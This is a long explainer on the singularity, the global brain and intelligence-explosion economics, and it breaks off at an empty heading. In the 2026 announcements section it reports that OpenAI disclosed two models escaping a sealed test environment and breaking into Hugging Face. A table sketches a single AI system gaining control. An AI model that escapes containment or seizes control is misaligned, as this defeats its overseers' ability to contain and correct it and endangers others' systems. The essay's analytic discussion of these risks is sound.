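# The Singularity and the Global Human-Machine Mind: Plausibility, Speed and Effects on Institutions

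## What is meant by the singularity and by a global mind

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that the old ways of predicting and running human affairs stop working. A global mind is a hypothetical single planetary intelligence that the world's people, computers and the links between them might form in the long run. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists have discussed both ideas for decades. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close, and the term moved into the business press. By then it had at least three meanings.

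### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest sense of "singularity" appears in Stanisław Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life as people knew it could not go on. Later writers tend to quote the line as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary, and it does not mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function takes practically every value and approaches no limit. Both men would have known the term well. If Ulam had this meaning in mind, he was describing a future that nobody can extrapolate, rather than one of infinite speed.

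In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected technology to create minds greater than human ones, leading to a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can try things out on real bodies, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. Minds that ran such trials faster still would surpass humans as far as humans surpass animals. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and thought the post-human era might follow the triggering event within a month or two, or a day or two. What comes afterward is probably less unpredictable than he suggests, since he goes on to guess at it himself. It may be possible to foresee an outcome without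 foreseeing the steps, as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves.

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism before Vinge did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought this would more probably than not happen within the twentieth century, but it did not. His idea is narrower than Vinge's horizon and easier to check, because an observer can look at whether AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and they usually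 keep "intelligence explosion" for the case where it packs years of AI progress into months or less.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a future period of technological change rapid and deep enough to transform human life permanently. He attributes this change to a long trend he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each technology helps people build the next and the pace of invention doubles about every decade. By 2100, the pace would be 1,024 times what it was in 2000. Counting each decade at its closing pace gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is Kurzweil's figure for the century. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, a merger of people with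 their machines, around 2045. He still held to both dates in an interview about his 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday.

The evidence for this trend is stronger for computing than for invention in general. Kurzweil can chart the price of computing, and in his 2024 book he estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. His evidence on the pace of invention comes from lists of historical milestones, and the 2005 chapter uses fifteen lists. The people who compile such lists all know the recent past better than the remote past. Combining the lists averages out their disagreements but does not remove this shared bias.

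A singularity in one of these three senses may not be one in the others. Kurzweil's acceleration could continue for decades with people doing all the research. Good's explosion could start and finish inside a few laboratories before anyone outside noticed much. A slow change can lead to a world that nobody at the start could have described.

### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Much of the dispute about speed concerns doubling times. A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil gives the example of a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water and returns seven doublings later, after a 128-fold increase, to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Exponential growth surprises people who expect a linear increase, but it is not runaway growth, because each doubling takes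 as long as the last.

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling times shrink. In the simplest case each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve is a hyperbola. Suppose that the first doubling takes ten years:

| Doublings | Size | Years elapsed if every doubling takes 10 years | Years elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
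| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

The right-hand column never reaches 20, however many doublings you add. Let a quantity of size x grow at the yearly rate a·xᵇ. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the rate rises as the quantity grows, and from a starting size of 1 the formula gives infinity after 1/(a·b) years. The table uses b = 1 and a = 0.05, so the quantity grows at 5 percent a year at size 1, 10 percent at size 2 and 20 percent at size 4, and the formula gives infinity at year 20.

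No physical quantity can reach infinity, so something must eventually stop hyperbolic growth, usually a shortage of some input. The useful question is how strong the feedback is and how long it lasts. Some economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the graph of 1/x, which is a hyperbola, but he forecasts a different kind of growth. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) claims "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth", under which doubling times shrink, but too slowly for growth to reach infinity in finite time. His *The Singularity is Nearer* describes the word as a metaphor for a shift that people cannot comprehend at their present level of intelligence.

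### Vinge's four routes, and the global mind among them

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user reasonably counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

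Networks and interfaces both lead to some union of people and machines. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Of the projects he proposed for it, the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was progressing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the singularity before anything else did. As evidence, he pointed to the system administrators of 1993, who helped one another on USENET, an early network of discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity without this "group mind". He also suggested that designers of software for teams regard the group as "a combination organism". The global mind was therefore one of the ways to reach the singularity in the essay that gave the idea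 its modern form. Vinge had hoped that this route would also be safer, but he did not find it so. He wrote that amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and that some people would see even an Internet that wakes up along with all of humanity as a nightmare.

The term "global brain" comes from the title of a 1982 book by Peter Russell, though the idea is older. It means the network of all people, computers and the links between them, seen as one distributed intelligence for the planet. In this analogy, web pages are the neurons and hyperlinks are the synapses. As in a brain, solutions emerge from the interaction of the parts, with nobody in command and no part holding the whole solution. Proponents attribute to this network a high degree of collective intelligence, which is the problem-solving ability of a group as distinct from that of its individual members. USENET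 already had collective intelligence to some degree.

A merged mind is a stronger idea, in which several brains, several machines, or some of each make up a single subject or a single agent. A subject has one point of view, and an agent has one set of aims on which it acts. Vinge imagined beings that copy and merge pieces of their egos, and whose self-awareness grows or shrinks to fit the problem in hand. He also wondered whether ethics might someday tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a million machines could join to become one and then separate again. But his forecast centres on a more modest merger, in which each person extends their brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". This would join each person to a machine, but could leave all eight billion people without a common mind.

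A network can therefore be intelligent without having experiences or aims of its own. USENET solved problems that would have defeated a lone administrator, but nobody supposes that it was conscious or wanted anything. Conversely, two linked brains might conceivably form a single subject that is no cleverer than either was alone. Evidence that linked people and machines solve problems well supports the idea of a global brain, but a merged mind would need evidence of shared experience or shared aims.

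### How fast, and one mind or many

Most disagreements about these ideas come down to two questions, how fast the change comes and whether it ends in one mind or many. Here "one" includes both a merged mind and a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be an AI or a world government, and need not be conscious. The answers to the two questions combine in four ways.

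| | One | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A single AI system improves itself ahead of every rival and ends up in control, or a network "wakes up" in days. | Several laboratories or states reach superhuman AI almost together, and their systems trade, compete or fight faster than people can follow. |
| Slow | Over decades people, firms and machines come to depend on one network so heavily that the planet acts as a unit. | AI spreads somewhat as electricity did. People extend themselves with machines and remain separate persons, firms and states. |

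Vinge belongs in the fast row and could go in either column. Accounts of the global brain usually describe a slow process that ends in one mind. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level AI and merger, which is slower than Vinge's month or two.

What counts as "fast" also depends on where one looks. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work, governments have to acquire expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. Fast and slow are hard to distinguish even inside the laboratories. A November 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion observes that within three years AI went from failing at sums to solving problems too hard for any human mathematician, and that this does not count as an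 intelligence explosion. Over a short period, a steep exponential looks much like the early part of a hyperbola. Only the doubling times distinguish the two, and it takes several doublings to see whether those times are shrinking.

### The announcements of 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as Fortune (2025) reported. His essay, "The Gentle Singularity", made a milder claim than that line suggests. Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code fully autonomously.

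In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer event with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was here, and on 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another leading American AI laboratory, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

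The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that as far as he knew none of these executives had defined the word. That is nearly right, but Hassabis did tell a reporter that in his interpretation it "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). Under that definition, the claim that we have reached the singularity can hardly be false. Marcus then tested the claim against other people's definitions. He found that humans can still switch the systems off and have not merged with computers, and that AI falls well short of Good's machine. By his count, it could do at most two of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, though that count dates from the summer and AI has since advanced, at least in mathematics.

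Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), judged Altman's claim by Vinge's definition and raised two objections. They argue first that today's models cannot make themselves smarter, because a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed while it runs, and a better model takes another training run that humans start. This objection has less force against Good's loop, because a model with fixed weights could still design its successor. But the loop depends on AI doing the designing, and according to Axios, people in August 2026 still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing. Riemer and Peter also object that "surpass" has no clear meaning, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a problem for Vinge, who defined the singularity by superhuman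 intelligence, but less of one for Good's loop, which would need only one ability, AI research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". If he is right, the fact that life in 2026 seems ordinary is not evidence for or against our having passed such a point. Recursive self-improvement is easier to test for. Bostrom saw its "first stirrings" in current systems, and Axios judged in August that the industry had not yet fully achieved it, though parts of the loop were emerging.

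## Arguments that machine intelligence would run away, and the objections

Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once people built a machine that surpassed them at everything, including design. Such a machine could build a better machine than any that people could build. Since people built the first machine, it could build one better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good thought that people would then never need to invent anything else.

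Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His reasoning yields a series of machines, each better than the last, but doesn't show how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI could do all AI research without progress accelerating, if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Good also compared his machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), whereas a modern AI system is built by many people using tools that others made. A machine could outdo each of those people individually without outdoing all of them together. This gap in the argument is probably small, since a laboratory could run many copies of such a machine, though people disagree about how much the copies would add.

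### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with premises that an opponent can deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

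1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claimed much less than Vinge or Kurzweil. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it by 2040, which now looks cautious.

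He gives two reasons for expecting human-level AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle copy closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Human reproduction reliably makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to adjust it to produce geniuses, and a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this step looks more plausible than it did in 2010, unless human intelligence is near an upper limit. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached such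 a limit.

The step to AI++ repeats Good's argument but states its hidden assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the first AI+ exceeds its makers by 10 percent and that every system can build a successor 10 percent better than itself. After a hundred generations, intelligence has grown almost 14,000-fold. Now suppose that the gain halves each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. Every machine still builds a better one, so Good's argument fits this case equally well, but no machine ever exceeds the original makers by more than about 21 percent.

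Chalmers offers only a little evidence that the gains would not shrink. He expects a 10 percent improvement in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that make the next improvement larger. He adds that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would design nothing important.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a companion argument in 1985 about speed instead of intelligence. If computers double in speed after two years of work by researchers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this short of infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that the series finishes only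 if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. He thinks this is highly unlikely, because making a new chip or training a new model always takes some minimum time. Once rounds reached that minimum, progress could still be very fast, but it would settle into something like an exponential.

Chalmers also lists what could prevent an intelligence explosion. There may be no ability that amplifies itself, because of a ceiling, because people are not clever enough to start the process, or because returns diminish. An ability might also amplify itself without improving the abilities people care about, so that programming skill soared while skill at making peace stayed the same. Or people or machines might be able to build better successors but not do so, because of war or other disasters, shortages of energy or money, government bans, or AI systems deciding that a cleverer successor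 is not in their interest. Chalmers considers a lack of will, or deliberate prevention, the most likely of these. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not attempt it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to reach an explosion first. Ord has since included monthly speed limits on capability gains and enforced pauses among the possible policies.

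### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Kurzweil argues that technology has always sped up its own development, and he extrapolates that trend without relying on Good's ultraintelligent machine. He prefers a doubly exponential curve, roughly because the number of researchers grows and each one becomes somewhat more productive as it does. Ord notes that Kurzweil rejected steeper curves that reach infinity on a definite date because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

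Kurzweil's data on the pace of invention are skewed toward the recent past, which the people who compile lists of milestones know best. Even perfect data would not establish his forecast. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and for much of the century grew exponentially or even faster. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model under which the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The figures available in 1960 could not have shown when growth would slow, because the main cause, smaller families, had barely begun to take effect in most of the world.

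Fitted trends also don't show how much effort it took to sustain them. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept to the trend by adding more and more people and money. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that this effort will keep growing or that machines will take over the work. The second assumption is Good's argument, so the case from accelerating returns is less independent of his than it looks.

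### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that the growth of machine intelligence will accelerate, and keep accelerating, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He does not call this impossible, but thinks its defenders need strong evidence and have not supplied it.

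His criticism of the evidence is persuasive. Chalmers's remark about Turing covers only one moment, at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but none of them designed what he did. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, as the proportionality thesis requires.

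Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the speed of improvement as the design effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. He supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. If the system then supplies the effort itself, its capacity in the model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But the effort was not constant, as the semiconductor figures show, and a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence. When Thorstad corrects for both, Bostrom's model does not produce even exponential growth.

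His positive case is more mixed. He asks for extraordinary evidence because sustained acceleration is an unusual prediction, but population growth is again at least one precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive, as one would expect if more people have more ideas and more ideas feed more people. That acceleration lasted across several orders of magnitude before it stopped, so both sides can cite it.

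Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easy discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad expects similar diminishing returns in AI whether people or machines do the research, since greater intelligence does not replace the easy discoveries already made.

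Ideas do seem to get harder to find, and economists who model an explosion assume so too. But unlike a new drug, a software improvement can add researchers. If it halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. Whether the extra researchers make up for the harder problems depends on the size of each effect. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion happens if and only if the combined returns exceed 1. The drug and crop figures show that ideas get harder to find, but not whether this happens fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra researchers.

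The objection from bottlenecks is more serious, because it doesn't rest on an analogy with other industries. If a laboratory speeds up nine-tenths of a job without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. In AI research the slow part may be running experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptics' view that plentiful thinking cannot make up for scarce computing power, since somebody has to test the ideas and the tests use a lot of it. Still, a tenfold speed-up would pack years of progress into months, which is what most people in the field mean by an intelligence explosion.

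Several of Thorstad's critics defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, distinguishes a strong version from a weak one and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but holds that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad thinks that certain weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, so the two sides may be closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

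His point about physical limits is true but settles little. The best chips already use transistors only about ten atoms across, and new semiconductor plants cost billions. Chalmers answers that human brains are probably nowhere near the limits of physics, so there is plenty of room above them. Ord thinks an explosion might stall well below those limits, for instance at the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, though nobody knows how high that is.

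The remaining objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

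Ord replies that whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings, the usual measure in chess, are logarithms of playing strength. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. Both descriptions are correct, and game results cannot establish which scale is right for intelligence. Chalmers had similarly noted that for any measure on which his own argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

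The loop depends on how much research the extra computing produces. A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that a model's accuracy rises only linearly as computing rises exponentially, so doubling the computing does not make the model twice as good a researcher. One of its authors answered that the extra computing could instead run more copies of the model on different problems, as if a laboratory could duplicate Ava, its most talented engineer, instead of hiring ever weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all of Ava's blind spots. A real laboratory could test this by running the copies.

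### Skill at AI research, and whether it is enough

Riemer and Peter object that "surpass" has no clear meaning because intelligence is not a single scale. If they are right, Chalmers's premises are also in doubt, because his term "AI+" may not refer to anything.

Chalmers replied to this in 2010 that the argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. For example, if programming ability explodes and some kind of reasoning reliably improves along with it, that kind of reasoning explodes as well. The argument therefore doesn't require measuring general intelligence. The relevant ability here is skill at AI research.

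The reply works, but it leaves two problems. First, AI research itself takes several skills, including writing code, deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when an odd result matters. Whichever of these the machines do worst will slow down the rest, and Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as a reason why research might go on needing people. Second, they separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks of AI research, from the broad ones that the wider economy uses, and the narrow kind could accelerate without the broad kind. This is Chalmers's worry about programming and peace-making in economists' terms. AI might become explosively better at making AI cheap to train while medicine and law changed slowly, which would be an intelligence explosion of a sort, but without the wider change expected of a singularity.

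### How far a system can get by thinking

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen doubts that a machine could become much more intelligent by improving itself. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a response to Chalmers, he argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to come only from a network of people and machines, the global brain.

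Language models complicate the 2012 objection. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, grants that they show remarkable intelligence and draw on far more knowledge than any person has, but he traces that knowledge, and their values, to text that people wrote. On this view a language model was never a brain in a vat, because it was trained on a large part of the human record. Part of the objection still holds, since a system that has absorbed what people wrote down will not learn new facts about the world by thinking alone.

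Mathematics is an example of how much thinking alone can do. The Noahpinion post of November 2026 noted that AI now solves problems too hard for any human mathematician.

Ord cites an early, minor example of AI helping with AI research. In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained a system to find quicker ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run. They set up the search as a game in which each move was one multiplication and fewer moves scored better. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids in 47 multiplications. The previous best method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49.

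None of this required new observations of the world. The system can use algebra to check whether a method gives the right product, so it can test one method after another as fast as its computers run. Ord observes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks like this, where a machine can verify the answer, and that performance may level off on tasks where it cannot.

Heylighen could fairly reply that people chose the problem and set up the game. But the faster method was not in the human record, even after half a century of searching. Evidently, what people already know has many consequences they have not worked out.

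Most sciences have no such instant check. To find out whether a drug is safe, someone has to give it to patients and wait, and if a side effect takes five years to appear, the trial takes at least five years. Much of biology, chemistry, geology and astronomy also depends on measurements that researchers cannot speed up. Forecasting the weather, an economy or a war is harder still, because such systems are chaotic or full of people who react to one another. Ord expects that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and would find some predictions intractable. Better reasoning would still help researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each.

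AI research depends on experiments more than mathematics does but less than medicine. It needs no patients or telescopes, and a computer can often score the result. But nobody can yet prove that a new training method will work, so researchers have to train a model to find out, which takes time and computing power. Heylighen's objection, applied to the self-improvement loop, therefore becomes the objection about bottlenecks, and its strength depends on how many experiments each improvement takes.

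### The size of the returns

Most of what remains in dispute is a matter of quantity, including how many experiments an improvement takes, whether successive gains shrink, and whether a thousand copies of one researcher would do a thousand times the work. These all affect the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Software quality is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power.) Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this value is above 1. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though every machine still builds a better one. Good's reasoning and Thorstad's comparison with the fishing pond are as sound at 0.8 as at 1.2, so neither shows whether progress would accelerate.

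In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data and an index of AI capabilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI to estimate when acceleration would sustain itself. They tentatively concluded that it would if a one-unit rise on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of their own gains suggest roughly 9 percent since coding agents arrived, with signs of a recent increase. The researchers warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain. In their view, the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and how much of the research AI already does. AI companies could measure all of these, and the researchers think it would be feasible to publish them.

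## The feedback loop that sets the speed of AI progress

A laboratory that halves the cost of running its AI researcher can run twice as many copies for the same money and use the extra ones to look for the next improvement. If it instead finds a cheaper way to train models, it can spend the savings on training a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. In both cases, better software increases research output, which improves the software further.

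Other technologies also feed back on themselves, as when better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI differs because it can take over more of the research, and they estimate the size of the workforce it might supply. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the daily labour of some twenty million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

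A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while chip factories and data centres take years to build. Researchers therefore ask whether the feedback loop could keep accelerating through software improvements alone, with the number of chips fixed. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

### The growth law

Most models of the loop start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

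dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, meaning the number of researchers weighted by their skill and speed. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β, so each time A doubles, the growth rate for the same research effort is divided by 2^β, which halves it if β = 1.

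With a fixed number of researchers, growth in AI software quality fades. It has been fairly steady because laboratories have kept adding people and computing power. Growth holds steady when the added effort just offsets the added difficulty, that is, when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality. The returns to research, r = λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort, and people estimate r from historical values of these two rates.

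If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supplies twice the effort, then E = kA. Substituting this into the law gives a growth rate of k^λ · A^(λ−β). When λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as software improves. When they are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. When λ is larger, r is above 1 and each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates without further outside help.

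Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of gains in training efficiency from software alone.

| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 6 days | 15 months |
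| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 21 months | 111 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the law held forever, quality would become infinite after 15.4 months at r = 2 and after 41 months at r = 1.2, so the law must break down at some point. Economists have mostly tested it on industries that grow by a few percent a year. The lower rows matter more in practice. A thousandfold gain takes a little over two years at r = 1.2 and more than nine at r = 0.8, and few estimates of r are precise enough to distinguish those two values.

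The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is safest when A measures how efficiently a model runs, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run on the same hardware. Existing estimates of r mostly measure training efficiency instead. More efficient training gives a laboratory a more capable model, and Chan and colleagues admit that treating this as a proportional increase in the number of researchers is questionable.

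### What the estimates of r are worth

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from full automation, as the table does, and asked whether r exceeds 1. They compared how often software doubles in several fields with how fast research input grows there. Other estimates use much the same method on different data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, counted the authors who publish in a field to estimate research effort, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from a figure for computer vision.

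| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Davidson and Houlden's adjusted estimate of r depends on a series of judgements. They began with a measured value of 1.4 and doubled it to 2.8, because better training methods produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones. They raised it to 4 to count gains made after the main training run, then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing. They cut it again to 1.7 because researchers had been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and then to 1.2 because they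 expect software research to resemble other fields as the easy gains run out. Each judgement is reasonable, but several change r by more than the 0.2 that separates the final estimate from 1. Their roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates also depends on the range they chose for r, since 58 percent of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

The correction for hardware scale may be too small. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. One of these is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a great deal in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find that its estimate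 of r from the boom years was too high. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected scale to keep growing. With fixed hardware they would look for other methods, though nobody knows how much they would find.

Two estimates with the same r can still give very different speeds. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden put the corresponding exponent at 0.3, to allow for duplicated effort and for the experiments that researchers have to run. If λ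 is 0.3 and r is still 1.4, the same formula gives a tenfold acceleration after about six years and about 40 doublings.

### A jump at the start and a ceiling at the end

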